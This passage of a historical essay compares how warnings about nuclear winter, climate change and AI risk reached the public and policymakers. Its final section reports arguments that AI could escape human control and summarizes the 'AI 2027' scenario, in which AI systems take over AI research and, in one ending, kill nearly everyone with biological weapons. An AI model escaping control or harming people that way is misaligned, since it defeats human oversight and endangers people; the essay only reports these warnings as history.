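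In 1984, Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson published early results from three-dimensional models in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*. With smoke held in place for one to three weeks, temperatures in continental interiors could drop well below freezing within days in any season. This supported the central point of TTAPS, although holding the smoke in place left out rain and much of the effect of wind.

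In December 1984 the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, finished a review that it published as a book in 1985. Its panel calculated that in a 6,500-megaton war that struck the largest cities of both alliances, smoke could block up to 99 percent of sunlight within days. The panel found nuclear winter plausible but wrote of "enormous uncertainties." Television coverage left out the uncertainties. According to a transcript from Retro Report, which makes documentaries about old news stories, NBC announced that the panel "agreed with Sagan." Sagan also treated the review as an endorsement. Jonathan Katz, a physicist on the panel, then wrote to *The New York Times* that the problem needed research and not "partisans claiming that it is settled."

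Thompson and Schneider published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986. They now had a model in which winds moved the smoke and rain removed some of it. The cooling was much smaller and shorter than in TTAPS, closer to the start of fall than to the depth of winter, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn." Thompson and Schneider considered a global apocalypse extremely unlikely, but they still saw a danger because a few cold weeks in the growing season can ruin a harvest. The nickname nevertheless made the change sound like a retraction. Their case against the strongest form of the warning was especially credible because their earlier work had supported the warning.

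The TTAPS scientists themselves published lower estimates of cooling in *Science* in 1990. They estimated that a full-scale war in summer would cool land in the northern middle latitudes by an average of 10 to 20 °C, with freezing temperatures in some regions. This was milder than the 1983 baseline but still far colder than any summer in recorded history. *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, in The Scientist, observed that the story had by then long since left the front pages and public view. Downs would have expected attention to fade even though neither the scientific dispute nor the danger had ended.

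### The Kuwait forecast

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Sagan warned on ABC's *Nightline* that if Iraq carried out its threat to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The physicist Fred Singer, a longtime critic of nuclear winter, said on the same program that rain would wash the smoke out within days. Iraqi forces set more than 600 wells on fire. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew research aircraft through the smoke and reported in *Science* in 1992 that it absorbed about three quarters of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf. The smoke stayed low, was less black than expected and did not last long, so they judged its global effects probably insignificant. Sagan later listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

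The failure counts against the forecast more than against nuclear winter. Oil wells spread across a desert release their heat over a wide area, while a burning city might produce one strong column of rising air that carries soot into the stratosphere. But nuclear winter depends on soot rising that high, and Sagan had publicly misjudged how high the oil smoke would rise. Viewers who could not check the physics could reasonably trust him a little less on nuclear winter too.

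### Later models

Research revived in 2007, when scientists at universities and civilian agencies began to model smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. Ross reports that they also found that a war between the United States and Russia could still cool the planet as much as the last ice age did, despite much smaller arsenals. In these newer models, sunlight heats the soot and lifts it, so it stays in the stratosphere for years, and the coldest period comes two or three years after the war. The models forecast a longer cooling than the months of deep cold that TTAPS calculated, with famine as the main danger.

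Scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories have again disputed how severe a nuclear winter would be, mainly by questioning how much soot would rise high enough to cause one. Ross argues that their employers benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture. The same argument applies to the other side, since many of the first nuclear winter researchers opposed the arms race. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, concluded that political interests had affected both the models' assumptions and the criticisms of the models. In private, the laboratories were not always skeptical. A 1983 internal study at Lawrence Livermore, the weapons laboratory where several leading critics worked, estimated that a full-scale war could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool the continents by up to 30 °C. The National Security Archive, a private group that collects declassified documents,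 published the study in 2024.

The 2025 review by the National Academies left the matter unsettled, and its committee ran no models of its own. The committee noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than any country now has, and proposed that modelers instead simulate wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and a single explosion. It also wanted several research groups to run the same cases and compare results, as climate scientists do. According to Ross, the committee found that most studies agree the planet would cool substantially if large amounts of soot reached the upper atmosphere, but conflict on whether the soot would get there. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

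After four decades, the mechanism behind nuclear winter still holds up, but Sagan was too confident about the details and was wrong to tell the public in 1983 that the remaining arguments were minor. Those who declared the theory dead after 1986 were also wrong.

### What Sagan lost, and with whom

Before 1983 Sagan was already the best-known scientist in the United States, with a Pulitzer Prize and the television series *Cosmos*. Nuclear winter hurt his reputation most among physical scientists. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, wrote that talk of the consequences should wait until scientists better understood the assumptions. According to Ross, Edward Teller, the Livermore physicist known for his work on the hydrogen bomb, called Sagan a "propagandizer." Teller's scientific argument, however, was only that too much remained unknown. In 1986 the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel complained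 in *Nature* that nuclear winter research had become notorious for a lack of scientific integrity. Teller had policies to defend, but Emanuel's complaint is harder to attribute to a stake in the arms race.

Conservative commentators attacked Sagan personally. According to the historian Lawrence Badash, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, the columnist William F. Buckley Jr. wrote that Sagan was "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me." The public associated nuclear winter with Sagan alone, so people's feelings about him affected their judgment of a paper on which he was the last of five authors.

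Other audiences continued to listen to Sagan. Congressional committees invited him to testify in 1984 and 1985, and Pope John Paul II asked him to discuss nuclear winter. In 1985, the American Physical Society gave Sagan and his TTAPS colleagues its Leo Szilard award for work in the public interest. Sagan's later books sold well. No series of polls tracked public trust in him before and after the article, so a loss of trust among ordinary readers is possible but undocumented.

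The most often cited penalty came in 1992, when members of the National Academy of Sciences voted not to elect Sagan. His *Parade* article was probably not the only cause, since the vote came nine years later, after the Kuwait forecast, and some of the hostility was much older. Marsh quotes an admiring 1963 profile that described Sagan's air of confidence as provoking and a cause of rancor. Reviewers criticized him in the 1970s for writing about brain science, which was outside his field, and some colleagues mocked *Cosmos*. Two years after the vote, the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal, its highest honor for the use of science for the public good. Some members evidently valued his popular work but doubted that his research was good enough.

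Sagan's coauthors offer a rough comparison because they signed the same paper but sought much less publicity. Turco won a MacArthur fellowship in 1986, and Toon has remained a leading researcher on the subject. The paper did not ruin their careers, which suggests that Sagan's troubles had more to do with his prominence and manner than with the science. Four coauthors are too few to prove it, and none of them was already famous. Marsh argues that Sagan's reputation and his scientific claims affected each other, and the record fits that better than the simpler account that one magazine article destroyed his reputation.

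### Washington's response

Nuclear winter reached the policy agenda quickly. Records assembled by the National Security Archive (2022) show that by February 1984 the Defense Nuclear Agency was briefing officials on the "atmospheric trauma" that smoke would cause. Congressional committees held hearings in July and September 1984 and in March and October 1985. Federal agencies spent about $3.5 million on nuclear winter research in fiscal year 1985 and planned to spend $5.5 million in 1986. By comparison, Congress gave about $1.4 billion in 1985 to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield.

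Sagan wanted deep cuts in nuclear arsenals as well as research. In *Foreign Affairs* he proposed a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war might set off the climatic catastrophe. To get below it, the two superpowers would have to give up all but a small percentage of their close to 50,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds. He also argued that a large first strike would be suicidal even if the victim never fired back, because the cold and dark would reach the attacker within days or weeks.

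Others drew the opposite conclusions from the same science. Maccabee argued that if burning cities caused nuclear winter, the United States should aim at military targets instead, with smaller and more accurate warheads, and build shelters and missile defenses. On this view, a freeze on nuclear weapons would lock in the older and dirtier ones. Sagan had already conceded that small warheads that burrow before exploding might avoid nuclear winter, but warned that they would be the perfect weapon for a first strike. *Nuclear strategy and nuclear winter* (1991), a review in the journal *World Politics*, describes how doves used the finding to argue for arms control, disarmament or deterrence based on the threat to cities, while hawks took it as support for their own program. The warning divided people mostly along lines that had existed in the nuclear debate for years, so this is weak evidence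 that popularization caused the division.

The Pentagon responded in March 1985 with *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), a report to Congress by Reagan's secretary of defense. It reviewed the science and then discussed policy implications, including deterrence, modernization of nuclear forces, SDI and civil defense. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*, the Pentagon accepted that a nuclear war could cause a civilization-ending freeze but saw no need to re-examine its strategy. It reasoned that the arms buildup would prevent nuclear war and therefore nuclear winter, according to the publisher's summary of Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*. Sagan told a House hearing that he would have given the report a D in his graduate seminar, or perhaps a C minus on a good day.

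Some people within the government did raise harder questions. A separate report for the Defense Nuclear Agency, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, questioned whether civil defense plans would work in a long winter and considered what the finding might mean for the choice of targets, though it was not official policy. An interagency study in 1988 still projected severe disruption of food production and distribution. Officials had therefore accepted that the danger was possible and funded research on it, but kept their strategy. In Kingdon's terms, Sagan had put a problem before the government, but the administration already had a preferred policy that it could attach to the problem.

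### Did it help to end the arms race?

The claim that nuclear winter research influenced policy, which Robock and colleagues repeat in a mild form, rests largely on statements by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible." In a February 1985 interview with *The New York Times*, he recalled that a volcano had ruined a summer in the 1800s and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do. According to Smithsonian magazine, Gorbachev mentioned Carl Sagan as a major influence when he met Reagan in 1988. In 2000, Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that models by Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to act.

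Such statements have some value as evidence, since politicians rarely give climate models credit. But Gorbachev made them to American audiences after he had chosen his course, and a moral awakening is a more flattering motive than a failing economy. The theory also suited Soviet campaigns against American weapons programs, and Soviet scientists had produced their own simulations by 1983. The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, a US intelligence assessment, concluded that American analysts knew what Soviet leaders said publicly about nuclear winter but not what they privately believed.

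Reagan made his best-known statement on nuclear war, that it "cannot be won and must never be fought," in a radio address in April 1982, a year and a half before the *Parade* article publicized nuclear winter. The joint declaration of 1985 repeated those words. His conviction therefore cannot have come from the theory, though the theory may have strengthened it.

The change of leadership in Moscow also explains the timing better than the warnings about nuclear winter do. Soviet scientists were already publicizing the danger under Gorbachev's two predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, but neither leader changed course. Gorbachev did, under pressure from the cost of the arms race, and the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986 gave him direct experience of a nuclear disaster. Western leaders had their own reasons to worry, including mass protests and the television film *The Day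 After*, which ABC broadcast three weeks after Sagan's article.

If fear of nuclear winter had determined how far the two sides cut their arsenals, the treaty negotiators should have aimed for something like Sagan's threshold. The treaty of 1987 abolished one class of missiles and did not affect most warheads. The START treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, more than twice Sagan's count of the world's cities with over 100,000 people. Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in 1986, so the treaties may understate what he wanted. Even so, nuclear winter was probably at most an additional argument for leaders who already had reasons to disarm. Better evidence for a larger role would be a record from before the treaties of Gorbachev or Reagan citing the climate as his reason for choosing one position over another.

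## The historical record on climate change

Global warming became a major news story in 1988, after researchers had published on it for decades and governments had commissioned reviews of their work. Nuclear winter, by contrast, became famous before most scientists could read the calculations. A few warnings about climate reached the public before 1988. Oreskes (2023) reports in *Dollars and Degrees* that in March 1969 a Seattle man sent an angry letter to his senator, Henry Jackson, after the poet Allen Ginsberg said on a television talk show that air pollution could doom the planet.

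### From the Charney report to 1987

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the claim that carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days and reviewed the existing computer models, including Hansen's. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the surface by about 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way. The group searched for an overlooked effect that could cancel the warming and found none. The best estimate of the UN's climate panel in 2021 was also 3 °C.

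Charney's group could not predict how the climate of any particular region would change. They also thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades, so that by the time anyone noticed it, much more would be inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board overseeing the study, warned in the foreword that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

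According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), the first front-page story on climate change in *The New York Times* came in 1981, after Hansen sent a reporter one of his papers a few days before publication. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned of a possibly catastrophic rise in temperature. Days later the National Academy published a much calmer report, and Reagan administration officials used it to dismiss the EPA's as alarmist. By then, one could often guess people's views on global warming from their views on environmental regulation, so some of the political division began before the issue had a mass audience.

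### The hearing of June 23, 1988

Hansen testified to a Senate committee in November 1987 and got little coverage. He suggested to the staff of Senator Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, that a hearing in hot weather would get more. The next hearing took place during a severe drought, on a day when it was close to 100 °F (38 °C) in Washington.

It is uncertain how much Wirth did to make the hearing hot. In 2007 he told the PBS program *Frontline* that he and his staff had opened the windows the night before so that the air conditioning would not work. He later retracted the story. Lipsky, in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, believes the original story. He notes that Stephen Schneider, one of the scientists who had revised the nuclear winter estimates, wrote in 1989 that Wirth chose June 23 because it was the anniversary of the city's hottest recorded day. *The Washington Post* concluded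 in 2015 that a bill's timetable had determined the date.

Hansen wanted publicity. In *1988*, a draft of his memoirs, Hansen (2021) recalls telephoning an environmental lobbyist the day before the hearing to make sure reporters came. Wirth moved him to the front of the witness list. Hansen had also written a line for the press, that it was time to "stop waffling so much," but he forgot to use it at the hearing and gave it to reporters afterward.

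In his statement, Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, expressed different degrees of confidence in different claims.

| Claim | What Hansen told the Senate |
|---|---|
| The warming is a real trend and not chance | 99 percent confidence |
| The greenhouse effect is causing it | "A high degree of confidence" |
| Heat waves are becoming more likely | A result of his climate model, which he called an imperfect tool |
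| The greenhouse effect caused the 1988 drought | No one can blame a specific drought on it |

The 99 percent came from a simple comparison. The planet's average temperature typically varies by about 0.13 °C from year to year, and it had risen by about 0.4 °C:

0.4 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 3.1

A random fluctuation three times the typical size has less than a 1 percent chance of occurring. This calculation cannot identify a cause, and it assumes that slow natural changes are no larger than the yearly ones. Hansen attributed the warming to greenhouse gases because it was about as large as the models predicted and because the stratosphere was cooling while the ground warmed, a pattern those gases are expected to produce. He told the senators that these more detailed signs were "at best just beginning to emerge."

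Reporters merged Hansen's claims. *The New York Times* reported that he was 99 percent certain that the warming came from carbon dioxide and other artificial gases. A report from the time, republished by the Associated Press (2018), made the same mistake, though it correctly said that the drought could not be blamed on warming. Many other reports wrongly linked the two. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Greenhouse Effect’* (1988) reported that Hansen had told Congress of a possible link. Hansen tried to correct the impression on television with a pair of large dice. The die representing the climate of 1951 to 1980 had two red sides for hot summers, and the die for the end of the century had four.

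Scientists as well as reporters contributed to the confusion over the 99 percent figure. In *Global Warming*, his 1989 testimony to a House subcommittee, Schneider complained about the coverage but himself applied the figure to the cause of the warming. Hansen later wrote that the *Times* article conveyed his message accurately. The errors about the drought did more harm. When other scientists traced the drought to unusual temperatures in the Pacific, newspapers ran headlines saying that the greenhouse effect was not to blame. Hansen had never claimed that the greenhouse effect caused the drought, and Schneider called the result an "artificial debate."

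### What his colleagues thought

On the morning of the hearing, a senior NASA scientist told a meeting that "no respectable scientist" would say that anyone had detected human-made warming. Hansen, who was in the room finishing his statement, replied that he knew one who was about to. Afterward, several respected scientists rebuked him in public. The weather forecaster Jerome Namias was so angry about the drought that the oceanographer Wallace Broecker asked Hansen for a written clarification to read at a National Academy meeting. Hansen suspected that the Academy was considering him for membership, but he refused. He feared that news coverage would focus on the one flaw he admitted, a speculative remark about how the ocean might steer heat toward the Midwest.

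According to Schneider, some critics were reacting to newspaper accounts and had not read the testimony. The American Institute of Physics attributes the trouble mainly to Hansen's combative tone and the media's reaction to it. There was also a real scientific disagreement. Schneider supported early action, but in 1989 he thought it would take another decade or two to be sure of the greenhouse signal.

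The Academy elected Hansen in 1996, four years after it turned down Sagan. Both had gone to the public before most of their colleagues were convinced. But a technical journal had accepted the paper behind Hansen's testimony before he gave it, and the warming continued as he predicted, while Sagan's best-known later forecast, about the Kuwait oil fires, failed within months. Although two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more, they suggest that colleagues can forgive a scientist for publicity if the prediction proves correct.

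The hearing and the drought together brought lasting attention to the subject. The American Institute of Physics reports that newspapers published ten times as many articles on it in 1988 as in 1987, and that coverage later fell but stayed well above its level in the early 1980s. The share of Americans who had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from 38 percent in 1981 to 58 percent in September 1988. However, about half the public already knew of the problem when the summer began, so the summer may account for less than half of the increase.

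### A panel to state what experts agree on

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) first met in November 1988, but governments had set its creation in motion more than a year earlier, before the publicity about climate change in the summer of 1988. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) traces the panel to a 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria, where scientists agreed that the first half of the next century could bring more warming than humans had ever experienced. The head of the UN Environment Programme then urged the US secretary of state to act. American agencies disagreed about how serious the problem was, and as a compromise they proposed that governments assess the science together. The World Meteorological Organization adopted the idea in mid-1987.

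The Reagan administration also had a political motive. It worried about strong statements from independent scientists and wanted a government-controlled assessment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC*. Oppenheimer, who testified beside Hansen in 1988, writes in *How the IPCC Got Started* that the panel exists partly because the administration miscalculated.

The IPCC reviews published studies and does no research of its own. Governments and other organizations nominate the scientists who do the review, and outside experts and officials comment on the drafts. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line. The reports use fixed terms for probability, so readers can follow how the scientists' judgment has changed.

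| Report | The panel's judgment on human influence |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Clear detection is probably a decade or more away |
| 1995 | The evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the recent warming (above 66 percent) |
| 2007 | "Very likely" (above 90 percent) |
| 2013 | Humans are "extremely likely" to be the main cause (above 95 percent) |
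| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet |

Because the panel was cautious, it said nothing similar to Hansen's conclusion until seven years after he had reached it. But while a senator who doubted Hansen in 1988 could find respected scientists who doubted him too, by 1995 a doubter had to explain why a large group of specialists had agreed on the panel's wording and why governments that export oil had accepted it. Agrawala argues that when uncertainties are this large and stakes this high, influence depends on who states a conclusion and how they reached it, as well as on what it is.

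Critics questioned both the scientific consensus and the IPCC's process. *Global Warming* (Lindzen, 1992), an article by an atmospheric scientist at MIT, questioned whether the consensus existed. In 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, writing in *The Wall Street Journal*, accused IPCC authors of improperly changing a chapter after delegates had accepted it. The authors replied that they had made the changes in response to review comments, as the rules required. It is hard to measure how much credibility the panel added, because the evidence for warming became stronger over the same years.

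### The organized reply

Seitz (not Russell Seitz, the critic of nuclear winter) was a former president of the National Academy of Sciences. In 1984 he, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute in Washington to defend Reagan's missile shield against its scientific critics. All three were eminent physicists. Jastrow had founded the NASA institute that Hansen now ran, and Nierenberg had chaired the committee that wrote the Academy's 1983 report, which was calm in tone.

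As the Cold War ended, the George C. Marshall Institute turned to climate change. In a 1989 report, it attributed most of the past century's warming to the sun and predicted little warming to come. To argue that carbon dioxide did not explain the temperature record, it printed only the top part of a graph by James Hansen. The omitted lower parts, which added the effects of volcanoes and the sun, matched the record much better. Members of the institute briefed the White House. Its co-founder Robert Jastrow, who had an interest in believing the report was influential, told an oil industry official in 1991 that scientists generally held it responsible for the administration's opposition to carbon taxes.

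In 1989 oil, coal, car and power companies formed their own group, the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against emissions limits and stressed the uncertainty of the science. Its own technical advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established and could not be denied. They also rejected several of the skeptics' alternative explanations, but the coalition left that part out of the version it adopted.

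Oreskes and the historian Erik Conway told the best-known version of this story in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They argue that a few politically well-connected physicists challenged the science on a series of dangers, including tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Seitz, for example, had run a research program for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The physicists tried to keep each question looking open, because governments seldom regulate what scientists still seem to be debating. In Oreskes and Conway's account, their main motive was ideological. The physicists had spent their careers opposing communism and saw environmental regulation as a step toward it.

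The documents support much of this, especially the overlap of people and the repeated use of uncertainty as an argument. The account of motives is less well supported. Nierenberg's defenders, including his son, say that the 1983 report expressed its committee's shared view and that he did not slant it to suit the White House. Some skeptics held their scientific views sincerely, and a person with a political motive can still raise a fair objection.

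The campaign's effect is uncertain. According to Hansen, the main opponent of a climate treaty in the first Bush administration was the chief of staff, John Sununu, who saw it as a tool for people who wanted to stop economic growth. As governor of New Hampshire, Sununu had signed the country's first acid rain law, so he was not against environmental laws in general. He had a doctorate in engineering and his own doubts about the climate models. The Marshall Institute gave him useful arguments, but he might well have opposed the treaty without them.

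Meadows (1989), in a newspaper column on the backlash, wrote that once the greenhouse effect "was popularized, it was sure to become politicized." O'Donnell, in *Of loaded dice and heated arguments*, also dates the public relations war from Hansen's testimony. Publicity gave opponents a reason to organize because it made regulation more likely. But it did not immediately divide party leaders. Two months after the hearing, George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect."

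### The hacked emails

In November 2009, three weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than a thousand emails stolen from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. The unit maintained one of the main records of global temperature, and its scientists had contributed to IPCC reports. Critics called the affair "Climategate."

The most quoted email was from 1999. In it Phil Jones, later the unit's director, wrote that he had used a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline" in a graph. The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which scientists use for the period before there were thermometers. After about 1960, estimates from some trees stopped matching measured temperatures, and Jones replaced those later estimates with thermometer readings without marking the change on the graph. Many readers mistook the email for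 an admission that temperatures were falling.

Several inquiries followed. The most thorough, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, reported in 2010 that it did not doubt the scientists' rigor and honesty. It also found that they had not been open enough, and that the graph was misleading because it did not explain the splice. Britain's information commissioner concluded that the university had mishandled freedom of information requests for data. Some emails showed scientists discussing how to keep papers they disliked out of an IPCC report, although the report did cite those papers.

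The inquiries mostly examined conduct, so checking whether outsiders got the same temperatures was a better test of the science. NASA and another US agency already had similar records. Richard Muller, a physicist who had criticized climate research, then assembled a new record, partly with money from a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. By 2012 he had confirmed the warming and attributed nearly all of it to humans.

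Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues examined the effect on the public in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (2013). In their surveys, the share of Americans who believed that global warming was happening fell from 71 percent in late 2008 to 57 percent in January 2010. They concluded that the affair had reduced belief in global warming and trust in scientists, and that the loss of trust was mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. But the Pew Research Center had also found a drop from 71 to 57 percent in a poll finished about six weeks before the emails came out. The recession and the fight over a climate bill are more likely causes of most of the decline. The emails probably did the most damage among people who were already suspicious.

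### Attention and legislation

Members of Congress introduced some 32 climate bills in 1988, none of which led to a limit on greenhouse gas emissions. But in 1990 Congress passed a law that set up a permanent research program, which Lipsky reports now costs about $2.4 billion a year. Downs had predicted that programs founded at a peak of attention would outlast that attention.

Publicity could also shift the government's stated position. In May 1989 the White House budget office altered Hansen's testimony for another hearing, inserting sentences that cast doubt on his results. Hansen alerted Senator Al Gore, and the story was on the front page of *The New York Times* on the morning of the hearing. Within days the administration, which had told its diplomats to make no commitment, announced that it would support negotiations for a treaty. Hansen was still disappointed, because senators and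 reporters talked about censorship and ignored his new findings on floods and storms.

| Year | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | UN climate convention | Senate approved it; no binding limits on emissions |
| 1997 | Resolution on the terms of a new treaty | Senate passed it 95 to 0 |
| 2009–2010 | Cap on emissions with tradable permits | House passed it 219 to 212; Senate never voted |
| 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act | Became law after a 51 to 50 vote in the Senate |
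| 2025 | Tax and budget law | Ended or shortened many of the 2022 tax credits |

In the 1992 convention, governments promised to avoid dangerous interference with the climate, but they left out binding targets at the insistence of the United States. The Senate's 1997 resolution opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind rich countries to cut emissions without setting commitments for developing ones in the same period. The senators did not object on scientific grounds. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which set no such commitments for developing countries, but never sent it to the Senate. Senators who accepted the scientific warnings voted the same way as those who did not, which counts against the view that manufactured doubt explains American inaction. Doubt may still have mattered indirectly, by making emissions cuts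 seem less worth their economic cost.

By 2009 the conditions for passing a law looked much better. Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* had been a hit three years earlier, and Democrats held the White House and large majorities in Congress. The House passed its bill in June. But supporters needed 60 votes in the Senate, and several Democrats from states that depended on coal or heavy industry were reluctant. Unemployment was near 10 percent. The Senate leadership gave up in July 2010. The emails came out between the House vote and that decision, but the bill already faced these obstacles in the Senate.

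The Inflation Reduction Act passed under very different conditions. Voters were much more concerned about inflation than about the climate that summer. Democrats used a budget procedure that required only a simple majority, and Vice President Harris broke the tie in the Senate. The law offered roughly $370 billion for clean energy and related programs, mostly in tax credits and other subsidies, rather than capping emissions. Kingdon's theory fits these events well. Supporters had a proposal that the two most hesitant Democratic senators, Joe Manchin of coal-producing West Virginia and Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, accepted after changes, and they passed it while they had the votes.

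No Republican in Congress voted for the act, and it was vulnerable when control of Congress changed. In July 2025 Republicans ended the tax credits for electric cars and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects. That month the Energy Department published a report by five scientists who doubted the mainstream view. The EPA drew on the report when it proposed revoking its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for regulating them. Environmental groups sued over the report, and *DOE CWG Report "Moot"?* (Gavin, 2025), a post on a climate scientists' blog, reported that the department disbanded the five scientists' group in September. The EPA still revoked the finding in February 2026, arguing mainly that Congress had never given it the power to regulate these gases. A month earlier, President Trump had ordered the United States to withdraw from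 the IPCC and the 1992 convention.

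## How AI risk arguments reached a mass audience

The people who first warned that AI could escape human control had much less published research behind them than Hansen, who could draw on decades of climate research when he testified in 1988. They were a small group of philosophers and independent researchers, few of them employed as computer scientists, and for years they wrote mostly for one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has studied the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*. He also founded LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument took shape.

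### Bostrom, Musk and the first wide audience

In *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in July 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into a form that academics and executives would read. The book is dense and heavily qualified, and it might have stayed within universities if Elon Musk had not recommended it on Twitter in August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. People who saw only the post got a version of Bostrom's conclusion without his reasoning or qualifications. Many would also have assumed that Musk, a famous engineer, knew more about AI than they did, and in the cascade model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, one early voice can lead a crowd when people make that assumption.

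In 2015 the blogger Tim Urban wrote a long illustrated series on superintelligence after studying the subject for a little under a month, as a LessWrong reader later recalled. Sam Altman, who cofounded OpenAI with Musk and others that year, wrote in a blog post that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity," according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Several founders of leading AI companies gave similar warnings about their own product. This has no parallel in the nuclear winter or climate change cases, since oil companies did not tell the public in the 1980s that their product might end civilization.

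For most of the next decade, the movement's donors focused on elites. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, they put hundreds of millions of dollars into grants and nonprofit programs meant to persuade influential institutions that the risk was serious. People from those programs went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The public heard relatively little about the risk until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and millions of people could try it themselves.

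### The letters and the TIME article

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but no leading laboratory paused.

In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a shorter statement, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, along with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main rivals. The sentence didn't specify a date, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it.

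Campaigners have used the 2023 statement much as climate campaigners use the IPCC, but it is weaker evidence of agreement because a list of signatures leaves out everyone who declined or was never asked. The wording has also changed as campaigners repeat it. The British campaign group ControlAI says on its web page *Superintelligent AI* that top experts consider AI "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war." The signers had called the two risks similar priorities, which is a claim about what governments should work on and does not imply that the dangers are equally large.

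Yudkowsky thought the six-month pause was far too little. In an article for TIME that March, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with limits on computing power and no exceptions for governments or armies. Most of the attention went to his statement that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." Within days, a reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing.

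Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, recalls that TIME gave him one day to write his article for the magazine. He complains that opponents replaced his words with "bombing datacenters," or even "nuking" them, and so turned a proposal for enforcing a treaty into a call for terrorism. The complaint is fair about the invented quotations, but readers could also find the article's actual proposals alarming. It proposed attacking data centers in countries outside the treaty, and said that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

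### Podcasts, a scenario, a bestseller and a film

Long interviews suited the argument because it has many steps. In February 2023 Yudkowsky appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast *Bankless*, and at the end of March he talked for more than three hours with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Guests on long interviews have time to answer the host's objections, but the host is often not a specialist, and no reviewer checks the claims beforehand.

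Company heads also appeared on podcasts. In July 2025 Altman spoke with the comedian Theo Von for an hour and a half. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman agreed with almost all of Von's doubts about AI while offering a hopeful vision of the future. Platformer reported that on a podcast the same year, Altman compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

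In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had criticized the company's safety practices, published *AI 2027* online with four coauthors. In the story, told month by month, AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. In one ending, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and in the other, developers slow down and people keep control. The authors then considered 2027 the most likely year for the key events, but their median estimates were somewhat later, a distinction that people can easily lose when they retell a story with a date in its title.

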